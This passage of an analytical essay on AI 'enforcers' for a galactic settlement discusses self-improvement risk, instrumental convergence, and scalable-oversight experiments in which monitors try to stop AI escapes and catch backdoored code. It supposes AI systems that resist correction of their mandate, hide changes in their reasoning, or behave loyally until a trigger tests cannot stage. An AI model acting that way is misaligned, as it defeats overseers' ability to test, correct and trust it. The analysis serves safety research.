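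Testing couldn't establish the required reliability either. A thousand trials without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 0.3 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. The builders could run that many in simulation, but the simulated rebels would have to be as inventive as the real ones.

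How reliable the copies need to be also depends on what a failure would do. If a rebel can do no worse than keep its own star system, the settlement would lose only a billionth of its territory from ten failures among ten billion copies. Strong defences would help contain the rebels, provided their neighbours had already settled everything within reach. A rebel at the edge of unclaimed space would be much more dangerous because it could launch probes without nightwatchmen and expand faster than anyone could respond. If one rebel could trigger vacuum decay, even a single failure would be too many. A settlement might therefore divide territory securely enough but still fail to protect its parties from extinction.

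### One design or many?

Multiplying the number of systems by the chance of failure gives the expected number of failures, but doesn't show whether they would happen together. If every nightwatchman were identical, one flaw could disable them all or turn them against the people they were meant to protect. Stone makes a similar point about civilizations, arguing that if the same program ran every star system, the chance of a disaster would be close to either 0 or 1.

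Forethought considers using very different designs to enforce the same rules. This would prevent a single flaw from affecting every system, but each added design could have a flaw of its own. Suppose that any design has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, that the flaws are independent, and that a flawed design fails wherever it is used. If all ten billion systems use one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that enforcement fails in all of them and a 99 per cent chance that it fails in none. If they use 100 designs, each in 100 million systems, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one design fails, but practically no chance that they all do.

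The expected share of systems lost is 1 per cent in both cases, so the better choice depends on whether failures stay local. Parties worried mainly about losing territory should prefer many designs, since most of them would keep what they had. If one rebellious system could destroy everyone, a single design would be much safer.

Putting three different designs in every system and letting any two overrule the third might give some of the benefits of both. With the same invented numbers, the chance that at least two of the three are flawed is only about 0.03 per cent. But any two would have to be strong enough to defeat the third while still dominating the colony, which might be difficult if one improved much faster than the others. The flaws also might not be independent, since designs made by the same people, or by AI systems with similar training, could easily share a flaw.

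The copies' own research would complicate this choice. Nightwatchmen that left the Solar System with the same carefully tested design would face different parties, make different discoveries and improve themselves in different ways. After a million years, a settlement that started with that one design might have ten billion untested ones.

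## Can the enforcer improve itself without outgrowing its mandate?

Before they sign, the parties can test the first enforcer for years, study its internal workings and satisfy themselves that its only goal is to uphold the settlement. But while technology is still improving, a stronger system will soon have to replace it, and another will then have to replace that one. Within a few generations, the parties will depend on a system that only its predecessor has examined, and the predecessor may have approved it without fully understanding it.

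An enforcer that refuses to upgrade itself may lose its lead over the civilizations it polices. Upgrading carelessly could be worse, because the enforcer may keep its lead but no longer follow its mandate, and nobody would then be able to stop it.

### Why a narrow goal is not enough

Giving the enforcer such limited aims may not limit its growth. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even systems with harmless goals can behave harmfully, and that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. He also expected them to protect their goals from modification, defend themselves and acquire resources.

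In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls a similar idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. For example, a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still have a reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, which it could use to plan better for the planet or build stronger defences around it. Once self-copying probes exist, gathering resources takes so little effort that even a tiny benefit would justify it.

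If an enforcer's mandate includes staying ahead of the parties it polices, it always has a reason to acquire more resources. The parties keep inventing, so the job is never finished, and another galaxy would always make the enforcer's lead a little safer.

The mandate has to forbid the enforcer's own seizures outright, whatever they would prevent. Counting them as breaches might not be enough. Suppose the enforcer expects ten breaches over the next billion years and could prevent five of them by seizing one party's galaxy now. If its goal is to minimise the total number of breaches, it will seize the galaxy, because that leaves six breaches, including its own, instead of ten. Bostrom allows for goals that rule out an action, such as a final value that requires an agent to abstain from developing certain technologies.

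Upgrades might weaken such a prohibition. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro asked whether systems would still behave as intended after many generations of self-improvement, and argued that they would converge on a design based on microeconomic theory. He thought they would come to represent their goals as utility functions, which give every outcome a score. A strict prohibition could survive this change, but it could also become a penalty that the enforcer weighs against the benefits of breaking it.

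One of the convergent aims, preserving one's goal, helps the parties. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it still has that goal later, so the enforcer has its own reason to make sure its successors keep the mandate. But it has the same reason to resist anyone who tries to correct a mistake in the mandate. Forethought's nightwatchman is supposed to accept changes from legitimate authorities, and its builders would have to make that part of its goal from the start.

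### Trusting a smarter successor

An enforcer may want its successor to keep the mandate but be unable to tell whether it will. *Vingean reflection*, an introduction to this problem, uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, but they understood how it searched through possible moves, which gave them good grounds to believe that its play would be aimed at winning and effective.

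The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an AI system could reason about its own successors. The paper starts from the "Vingean principle". If a system could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason more abstractly.

Researchers first studied the problem with mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an enforcer acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the successor's future proofs in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that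 whatever those axioms prove safe is safe.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents an enforcer from proving that a successor with the same axioms will prove only true statements. For any statement X, if a set of axioms proves that "a proof of X would make X true", then the axioms already prove X. Axioms that proved this for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The enforcer could still trust a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before, which is no use to an enforcer that has to become more capable.

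Real AI systems are unlikely to base all their decisions on proofs, as MIRI acknowledges, and the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) offers some first results for such agents. In one, an agent that chooses a complete plan for every possible situation at once never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, provided that its success depends only on its outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and has no later self to trust. For an agent that decides as each situation arises, they first get a similar result only by assuming that its separate decisions already fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They describe all of this as mathematical sketches, far from practical advice.

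The condition about outward behaviour also fits an enforcer badly, because the parties will want to inspect how it thinks. They may turn against it over a change in its reasoning that has not yet affected its actions. This could discourage the enforcer from changing its reasoning, or encourage it to hide any changes it makes.

Even a complete theory of this kind would leave much unsolved. An agent that isn't trying to change its goals may still change them by accident, and a badly written mandate would persist as reliably as a good one.

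### Testing instead of proof

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* relies mostly on testing and supervision. It covers drift as well as upgrades, because even a system that never upgrades has to learn about the world, and learning may change how it understands its goals. After a thousand years of new physics, for example, an enforcer might understand "weapon" differently from the people who wrote its mandate. Digital error correction would not prevent this, because the computer would have stored and processed everything correctly.

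One remedy is to reset systems frequently to a state that the institution has already tested. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask for its judgment. The copy would have had no time to drift, but after a million years it would need a very long briefing, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the answer. Forethought therefore suggests giving several copies the evidence in different orders and letting them compare their conclusions.

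Systems that must study something for a long time can't start afresh every day. Copies that spend much less time on the subject could supervise them, and would have to approve each new insight or design. These supervisors might not recognise the best option, but they could block a catastrophic one.

Majority votes among copies can remove random drift. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that most of a group of five have drifted is about one in 100,000. For a group of eleven, it is about one in two billion. But if all the copies went through the same faulty upgrade, they may all vote the same way.

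Testing an upgrade is harder than testing for drift. When the tested system is no more capable than its testers, they should be able to spot anything that would reveal the test to it, and to recognise a harmful action. Neither is certain once the tested system is stronger. Forethought suggests making each new system only slightly more capable than the individual testers, and having several testers with more computing power check each of its decisions. The hope is that many fast testers together would be more capable than a single slower system slightly stronger than each of them.

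Testers cannot stage some situations. For example, nobody may be able to find the prime factors of a very large number, although anyone who saw the factors could check them by multiplying. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw those factors, and the testers could never show them to it. An event that unfolded over centuries might serve the same purpose, because simulating it would take so many resources. Forethought proposes supervising a system closely whenever it meets something the testers could not have produced, and looking for disloyal intentions in its internal workings.

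Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift with these methods. But the institution in the paper has a much easier task than an enforcer. It needs only roughly human-level AI, and it doesn't have to keep up with other people's AI systems because it can stop them from using any it considers dangerous. It can take as long as it likes to study each new system. An enforcer among parties that are free to innovate may have to approve an upgrade before it has finished testing it.

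### How well can a weaker system oversee a stronger one?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with language models. They had pairs of models of different strengths play four games, in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to prevent it. They measured general ability by the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven.

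The next table gives the estimated success rates when the system under oversight is 400 points stronger than the original overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find a killer hidden among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge hears two models argue for opposite answers and picks the correct one | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots harmful behaviour hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
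| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right about half the time.

The rates are not a forecast for an enforcer. Engels and colleagues calculated them from curves fitted to the results of individual games, without running the whole oversight process. The models misbehaved because the researchers instructed them to, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The hidden code was often obvious to humans. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also far behind those of late 2026. The overseers could not inspect their opponents' internal workings, although such inspection is one of Forethought's main safeguards. Still, the results make it hard to assume a system can reliably supervise another that is only moderately stronger.

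How the results changed with ability is probably more informative than the success rates. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers benefited more from greater general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, the opponents benefited more, mainly because stronger models were better at writing hidden code that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. An enforcer would do best to rely on forms of oversight that favour the overseer at equal ability and favour it more as both sides improve.

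Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of upgrades, in which each system that passes inspection becomes the overseer of the next. In their model, several small steps often work better than one large one, which supports Forethought's suggestion. But every step is another chance to fail, so the steps can be too small.

For example, suppose that an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 100 times for every loss, and that both sides' skill rises point for point with their general ability. The chance of safely reaching a system 400 points stronger is then about 91 per cent in one step, 94 per cent in two and 88 per cent in ten. Steps of roughly 174 points work best, but even they give only about a 54 per cent chance of safely reaching a system 4,000 points stronger.

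### How the risks add up

Any fixed risk per upgrade, however small, compounds over many upgrades. Suppose each upgrade has a 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting the mandate without anyone noticing in time. The chance that the mandate is still intact falls to about 50 per cent after 693 upgrades, 37 per cent after 1,000 and less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

Safety standards for other dangerous technologies would also be too low. Engels and colleagues cite a US limit of one serious core accident per 10,000 years of nuclear reactor operation. An enforcer with the same annual chance of losing its mandate would have a 50% chance of losing it within about 6,900 years.

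If there is no limit to the number of upgrades, the risk has to keep falling. Let *p*₁ be the risk of the first upgrade, *p*₂ that of the second, and so on. The chance that the mandate survives them all is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

As long as no single upgrade is certain to fail, this stays above zero only if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. The next table shows four possibilities, each starting at 0.1 per cent.

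| How the risk changes | Mandate intact after 1,000 upgrades | After a million | After unlimited upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 37% | practically nil | nil |
| Falls with the square root of the number of upgrades | 94% | 14% | nil |
| Falls in proportion to the number of upgrades | 99.3% | 98.6% | nil |
| Halves every time | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The third row shows that the mandate can last in practice even if the sum of the risks is infinite. It is certain to fail eventually, but the chance of failure stays below 50 per cent for more than 10^300 upgrades, which is more than any enforcer will ever make.

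The risk might not fall at all. The enforcer would learn from earlier upgrades and improve its inspection methods, but each new system might be harder to understand than the last, and the parties would keep creating situations that nobody had tested. The risks might also not be independent, because a system with a slightly corrupted mandate could approve a successor with a more corrupted one.

Technological limits would help by reducing the number of upgrades. On Forethought's earlier figures, better ideas could multiply the effective computing power of AI about 10^18-fold, which is about 60 doublings. If each upgrade doubled capability and carried a 0.1 per cent risk of breaking the mandate, the mandate would have about a 94 per cent chance of surviving them all. At the same risk per upgrade, the chance would fall to about 65 per cent if each upgrade added only 10 per cent, because the enforcer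 would need about 435 of them. With upgrades of 1 per cent, it would be less than 2 per cent. Smaller upgrades are safer overall only if the risk of each falls at least roughly in proportion to its size.

Another advantage of waiting for technology to mature is that a single enforcer could make all the upgrades before anyone left the Solar System. If ten billion copies in different star systems each made their own 60 upgrades, and the risks were independent, about 580 million copies would lose their mandates. With a single enforcer, there would be a 94 per cent chance that every copy started with the right mandate and a 6 per cent chance that none did, and the parties would have only one system to inspect closely.

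The calculations assume that the enforcer never recovers a lost mandate. It might recover one if earlier versions remained in storage and could undo an upgrade. If they noticed and reversed nine out of ten bad upgrades, the chance that the mandate would be intact after 1,000 upgrades would rise from 37 to about 90 per cent. But an earlier version would be weaker than the one it had to overrule, so it would need to find the fault before the new version took control of the weapons.

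### Freezing the enforcer's mind

The enforcer could avoid most of these risks by never changing the design of its mind. It would become more capable by adding copies, running them on faster hardware and giving them narrow tools, such as a program that tracks ships. The parties' original inspection would remain valid, and no tester would have to judge a system smarter than itself. Bostrom notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own, and good tools might provide that advice.

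This would work for tasks in which extra intelligence eventually stops helping. Engels and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always brings the count to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, however clever the opponent is. Detecting breaches may be another such task, since it depends more on sensors than on intelligence.

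Working out what a new machine is for may be much harder. Extra computation could help for a while. In Hex, about 15 times as much search made up for a tenfold gap in training. But if the parties' systems pulled ahead by ten such tenfold steps, and the same ratio held for each, the frozen enforcer would need about 580 billion times as much computation for each decision. In Hex, the benefit of extra search levelled off long before that.

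Narrow tools could make up part of the difference, particularly when their answers are easier to check than to find. An enforcer can safely use a very powerful program to find a mathematical proof, because it can check every step. It can also safely use one to design a better mirror if it can build the mirror and measure it. But if a program classifies an array of lasers as harmless and the enforcer can't check the reasoning, the enforcer has to trust the program. If it relied on programs like that for most of its important decisions, they would amount to a new and smarter enforcer, and the parties would need the same assurances about them as about any other successor.

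Adding copies could cause a similar problem. Forethought's testing scheme assumes that many systems can do things together that one cannot do alone, and the same would be true of a billion copies of the enforcer. The parties could inspect one copy thoroughly and still not know how a billion would behave as an organisation, so they would have to test the organisation as it grew.

A frozen enforcer would no longer be sufficient once the parties could prepare a breach that neither it nor any tool it could check would recognise. This might never happen if its builders froze it close to technological maturity. But if they froze it at roughly human level, because that was the most they could confidently inspect, it might happen soon after the parties developed much more capable systems. Forethought acknowledges that even an institution that already dominates the world could face a similar problem.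 If the institution relies on a less effective form of AI because that AI's goals are more stable, superior systems could threaten it, and it may have to stop anyone else from developing them.

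## What would capping the parties' technology involve, and would the cap hold?

An enforcer that never changes can keep its lead if the parties' strength is capped. Suppose the enforcer has 100 units of effective strength and lets no party rise above 10. Its lead over any one party never falls below tenfold, and nobody has to approve an upgrade. Ten parties together could still match it, so to keep a tenfold lead over all ten combined, it would have to hold each to one unit.

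The cap has to hold almost perfectly, however. If the parties' strength grows by 1 per cent a century while the enforcer stays the same, a tenfold lead disappears in about 23,000 years. To keep at least half of that lead for a billion years, the parties' growth would have to stay below about seven parts in 100 million per century. An enforcer that slowly improved could allow more growth, since it only has to improve as fast as the parties do. A cap can therefore limit how fast the parties grow rather than how strong they become, although this brings back some of the risk of upgrading the enforcer.

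In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed combining a cap with an enforcer that improves itself only slowly. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence, and it would have a mandate to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would also help abolish disease and scarcity, avoid actions that a strong majority of people opposed, and listen to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

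Goertzel wanted the AI Nanny to delay the "Singularity", a period of runaway technological change, but thought a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a version that would hold it off forever. A settlement meant to last billions of years would need something closer to the permanent version, unless the parties could reach technological maturity safely before the cap ended.

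Goertzel discusses the objection that the AI Nanny might not recognise a new technology smarter than itself. He replies by comparing the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. This is a good answer if the parties are unaided humans. But the parties to a settlement would have AI systems of their own, and if those were already as intelligent as the enforcer, the comparison would no longer apply.

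GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* reports another objection, from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that making such a system safe would require solving most or all of the problems of building a "friendly" superintelligence. Goertzel disagrees because he thinks the hardest problem is preserving goals through radical self-improvement, which the AI Nanny avoids. Both could be partly right, since a cap would spare the parties a long series of risky upgrades, but they would still have to get the first enforcer's goals right.

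Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* discusses a similar prohibition for a different reason. A weaker AI may be unable to oversee a stronger one, so a dominant institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI technology, "possibly by prohibiting all superior forms of AI", especially if its own AI is stable but second-best. Forethought still thinks it fairly likely that the institution could do without this prohibition. That seems too optimistic for an enforcer, which would have much less strength to spare.

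### Five kinds of cap

A technology cap could restrict what parties know, build or use. Limits on resources and travel restrict their strength less directly.

| Cap | What the enforcer must observe | What stays permitted | How a party could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on named technologies | Laboratories and factories that could produce anything on the list | Everything else | Invent a substitute that is not on the list |
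| Ceiling on AI capability | Computers and the systems running on them | AI below the ceiling and most other technology | Hide a better system, or combine many permitted ones |
| Resource cap | Holdings of matter, energy and territory | Any invention that fits within the limit | Use resources more efficiently, or pool them |
| Approval before use | New designs, and any use of unapproved ones | Research, and whatever the enforcer has approved | Use a design secretly, or submit one with a hidden purpose |
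| Control of departures | Launches, and the industry that could prepare them | Development at home | Launch something too small to notice |

A ban on named technologies leaves the parties the most freedom, but the list can only include dangers that someone has already thought of. A party banned from using lasers above a certain power might focus starlight with mirrors instead. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has proposed selective restrictions, which he calls "fine-grained relinquishment". Goertzel doubts that these would work without something like an AI Nanny. He argues that regulators are slow and that technology lets people do more and more damage with less money, education and intelligence.

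A ceiling on AI capability would cover far more, because AI systems would probably do most of the parties' inventing, but it would be hard to check. In its nightwatchman proposal, Forethought suggests that computers running two very different kinds of mind might look about the same from space. The enforcer could measure a computer's energy use, but that is a poor measure of how capable its software is. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a system of human-level intelligence could in principle use similarly little power. The enforcer would have to inspect the software itself, and keep inspecting it as the parties found ways to do more with the same hardware.

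Requiring approval before use has the advantage of forbidding unfamiliar inventions by default, but the enforcer would still have to judge each one correctly. Suppose the parties submit a million designs a year, one of which is dangerous, and the enforcer catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. It would still approve a dangerous design about once a century. It could reduce this risk by rejecting everything it didn't fully understand, but an enforcer of fixed intelligence would then reject more and more of what the parties invented.

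To control departures, the enforcer has to watch for fewer things. But Forethought finds it plausible that a nightwatchman would still have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system. How much it must monitor depends on how small a facility could build and launch a very fast probe. The control could end once people have settled every reachable star system, because a forbidden probe would then have no unclaimed territory to take. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might eventually switch themselves off, ideally after the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies out of one another's reach.

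### Stone's resource cap

Jordan Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* works out a resource cap in more detail. Some of the disasters that worry him, such as vacuum decay or the creation of strange matter, might take enormous energy. So he would find the smallest amount of resources that could cause such a disaster and forbid anyone to own that much. The limit might be one star system or a million.

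The enforcer would be the only actor with legal access to more, so it would have enough strength to eliminate anyone who exceeded the limit. While it had no enforcing to do, it could spend its resources on some good purpose chosen in advance. Stone thinks the arrangement would work well in practice as an overall design, but he lists several difficulties:

- The enforcer has to spread its forces widely enough to respond quickly but keep them concentrated enough to win.
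- Parties might pool their resources, either to cause a disaster or simply because they wanted to merge their cultures.
- Even with a council to program and oversee it, the enforcer might become corrupt, drift from its original values or cause a disaster itself.

To deal with pooling, Stone proposes detailed laws about collaboration, with the enforcer probably overseeing communications and drawing borders around resources. These laws add a lot to what began as a simple limit on ownership, and Stone sees a deep tension between such an enforcer and free will.

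A lower limit would also make it harder for parties to get around the cap by pooling their stars. Suppose triggering vacuum decay takes the output of 100 stars. Any two parties could do it together if each may own 99, but it would take at least twelve if each may own nine. In a galaxy with billions of parties, though, no reasonable limit would rule out every coalition, so the enforcer would still have to notice when separate parties began to act together.

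Nobody knows where to set the limit. Stone says vacuum decay, if it is possible at all, might take the energy of one star, 100 stars or an entire galaxy. The cap also does nothing about dangers that need little energy. He assumes for this proposal that self-replicating spacecraft and "memetic hazards", ideas that could bring down a civilization, either don't exist or pose no threat.

For a settlement that only divides territory, the limit could instead be a fraction of the enforcer's holdings, such as the tenth suggested earlier. The parties would have to know how much strength each could get from its resources, but not how vacuum decay works.

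### How a cap could fail

That amount changes as technology improves. Each time a party doubled its technology, the enforcer would have to halve the party's permitted resources to keep its strength the same. If technology doubled every ten years, a party would have to give up 99.9 per cent of its resources within a century, which few would accept. The same problem affects Stone's limit, since a method of triggering vacuum decay with a tenth of the energy would make the old limit ten times too high.

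Hidden research threatens the caps that restrict technology directly. It may matter more under a cap than in an open race, because a small secret laboratory no longer has to keep up with everyone else. Suppose all the parties together would take 100 years to double their technology without a cap, and a secret laboratory does 1 per cent as much research. If progress is proportional to effort, the laboratory will need 10,000 years for the same doubling, which is too soon for an enforcer planning for billions of years to ignore.

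But the laboratory also has to stay hidden the whole time. If the enforcer has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it in any year, the laboratory has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. A laboratory that needs only ten years has a 99 per cent chance of going unnoticed. Even mediocre inspections could therefore stop slow research, but a cap would be much less secure against a breakthrough that a small group could make quickly.

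The enforcer also has to know which dangers to look for. Stone guesses that at least half of the disasters that could destroy a galactic civilization are still undiscovered. Forethought's nightwatchmen would all learn of any new danger, but somebody has to discover it first. If only the parties do research, they may learn of the danger before the enforcer does. If the enforcer studies forbidden technologies itself, as Baruch wanted his atomic authority to do, it will accumulate the most dangerous knowledge, which a leak would give to the parties. Requiring the parties to disclose their discoveries would help if they complied, but a party could still hide a laboratory.

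The simplest option is to freeze all technological progress. Forethought describes how an institution extremely afraid of losing its original values could do this and avoid unfamiliar situations altogether. It warns that if progress stopped too early, the institution could be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. A cap set too low could leave an enforcer similarly helpless against a danger from outside.

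Outsiders never agreed to the cap and may have developed far beyond it. They could be aliens, or descendants of people who left before the enforcer was ready. Forethought cites a model suggesting that anyone from Earth will probably have to wait billions of years to see another civilization. Forethought also describes a period, starting in about 150 billion years, when only a few dozen nearby galaxies will be within reach. An institution that controlled all of them would never meet outsiders again. An enforcer that expected to meet aliens before then might need to be much stronger than it would need to be to police the parties. Stone suggests that the existence of aliens might also strengthen the case for expanding quickly.

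### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known story of a country giving up an important weapon comes from Japan. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, told it in a 1979 book that is still popular with advocates of arms control. According to Kirkus Reviews (1979), guns had proved superior to swords by 1575, when Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of European ones, but the Japanese gave up guns after 1637. They did not return to them for more than 200 years. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in 1853. Forethought, which uses the same example, says his visit motivated the Japanese government to take up firearms again, presumably because it feared a conflict with well-armed foreigners.

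*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) explains that Japanese historians reject much of the story, which would otherwise show that a technology cap could last for two centuries and then fail as soon as outsiders arrived. The ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi did order peasants to surrender their weapons in 1588, but in practice the order mostly restricted who could carry swords, in order to separate warriors from everyone else. Many peasants kept guns for hunting and for killing animals that damaged crops.

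Local records give some idea of how many guns peasants owned. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 and warriors only 200. After a major uprising ended in 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his area, and his successor gave them back the following year.

Gun production did fall. Workshops in Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but about 500 a year, or perhaps far fewer, by around 1700. Japanese gunmakers also kept making matchlocks, in which a burning cord lights the powder, long after European armies had replaced them. Japan may have limited the improvement of guns more successfully than their ownership, although a long peace may explain this just as well as regulation does.

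However, people did mostly stop shooting each other. Enomoto describes severe punishments for private violence, including a 1610 order threatening to wipe out any village whose members used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also seem to have had an informal understanding that neither would use guns against the other. Villages decided who could have a gun, and one took a gun from a man it considered selfish and gave it to someone it trusted more. As the domains took over security, peasants had less need to carry weapons. This looks like evidence for policing how people use a technology, which is closer to requiring approval before use than to a ban.

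Japan's strict modern gun laws have a different origin. After the Second World War, the Allied occupation ordered the population to disarm, and by the end of March 1946 the authorities had collected about 396,000 rifles and 898,000 Japanese swords. Most prefectures seem to have needed five or six rounds of collection, and some people buried their weapons. An authority with overwhelming strength could therefore impose a cap that the earlier government had never seriously attempted. But the Allies had already won the war, and they were looking for metal objects that they could recognize.

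We can't learn much from either period about whether an AI enforcer could restrain parties that kept inventing new technology. Villagers could recognise a gun and knew the person who wanted one. An AI enforcer might watch a civilization much more closely than villagers watched each other, but that civilization could have AI systems to help it avoid detection.

### The nuclear example

Nuclear non-proliferation is a closer parallel, because governments had to stop others from developing a dangerous technology that already existed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons, while other members promised not to acquire any. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

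Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining in 1991. It is hard to tell how much the treaty helped, because many countries may not have wanted nuclear weapons anyway, or may have preferred an ally's protection.

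Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. For decades they focused on sites and materials that governments had declared. Iraq had agreed to inspections but still ran a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site the inspectors regularly visited. They learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. A stronger inspection agreement followed in 1997, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

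Even at declared sites, small measurement errors matter. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A large plant might separate eight tonnes a year, so a 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Accounting alone therefore can't rule out that material has been diverted unnoticed, though cameras, seals and other checks reduce the risk.

Better technology has also made nuclear programmes easier to hide. Early American plants enriched uranium by forcing it through porous barriers, which took enormous buildings and huge amounts of electricity. Modern centrifuges do the same work with about a fiftieth of the electricity, so an inspector who relied on finding enormous power supplies would now miss a plant that could make material for bombs. Any limit on resources can become too loose in this way as efficiency improves.

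An enforcer could be much stricter than the agency, which can't use force and has to refer serious violations to the United Nations. But it would have a harder job. Nuclear inspectors look for a few rare materials and a process that physicists have understood since the 1940s. An AI system may leave no comparable physical trace, and a cap on technology in general would also have to cover weapons nobody has imagined yet. More than fifty years of partial success with one technology can't show whether a general cap is possible.

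### Which caps slow the parties down?

A cap slows the growth of the parties' strength only if they can't easily grow in some other way. Banning named technologies will often fail to slow it, because researchers who lose one project can move to another. Controlling departures stops a party from gaining new star systems but leaves it free to develop the one it has, so this would slow growth substantially only once that system's matter and energy had become the main limit.

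A resource cap and a ceiling on AI capability are more promising because both limit research. The earlier research equation gives a rough idea of how much this might help. Suppose a party's technology would take 100 years to double at first, and a cap then holds its research effort constant. The next table shows how long its technology would take to grow tenfold, which would cancel a fixed enforcer's tenfold technological lead if their resources stayed the same. The 100-year figure is invented, and the exponents come from the earlier estimates for the whole economy (one third) and for chips (5).

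| What happens to research | Years until technology has grown tenfold |
|---|---|
| No cap, and technology keeps doubling every 100 years | about 330 |
| Capped, with an exponent of one third | about 14,000 |
| The same, but better technology also speeds up research | about 3,300 |
| Capped, with an exponent of 5 | about 390 |
| The same, but better technology also speeds up research | about 200 |

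If only resources are capped, better technology still feeds back into research, because a party can improve its AI systems without using more energy. At an exponent of one third, progress becomes much slower anyway. At an exponent of 5, research accelerates despite the cap, and the tenfold lead disappears sooner than it would with steady doubling. If only AI capability is capped, a party can't build better AI researchers, but it can run more copies of the ones it has. Holding research effort constant would require both caps, and the limit on copies would have to account for more efficient chips, which can run more copies on the same energy.

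Even a combined cap that worked perfectly would only delay the loss of a fixed enforcer's lead, by thousands of years at the lower exponent and by a few decades at the higher one. Preventing that loss before technological maturity would also require a limit on the use of new discoveries. Requiring approval before use could limit the parties to advancing only as fast as the enforcer could understand and match their inventions. The enforcer would then have to improve too. If it refused, the limit would eventually become a complete ban on anything it couldn't understand.

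## How much of the parties' autonomy would survive?

A ban on everything the enforcer couldn't understand would hardly affect the group that wants to leave its galaxies as wilderness. The group that wants to fill its galaxies with happy minds might lose most of what it joined the agreement to get, and the group that only wanted to keep its options open would lose many of them.

The settlement was meant to leave each party free to govern its own share, and an enforcer could reduce that freedom in four ways. It could interfere with particular acts, such as by stopping the launch of a warship. It could have the power to interfere at any time, even if it never used that power. It could watch the parties, including while they did things it did not want to stop. And if it enforced a technology cap, it could take away their control over what they invented and what they became.

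A party may suffer one of these losses without the others. For example, people who never want to leave their star system lose almost nothing if the enforcer bans them from launching probes, but the enforcer still has to watch their factories.

### Nozick's minimal state

The settlement resembles an ideal that Nozick (1974) defended for human societies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. His minimal state, or "nightwatchman state," leaves people to form whatever communities they like. He thought people were too different for any one community to be best for all of them. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes his "framework for utopia" as a meta-utopia, in which many utopias can exist side by side.

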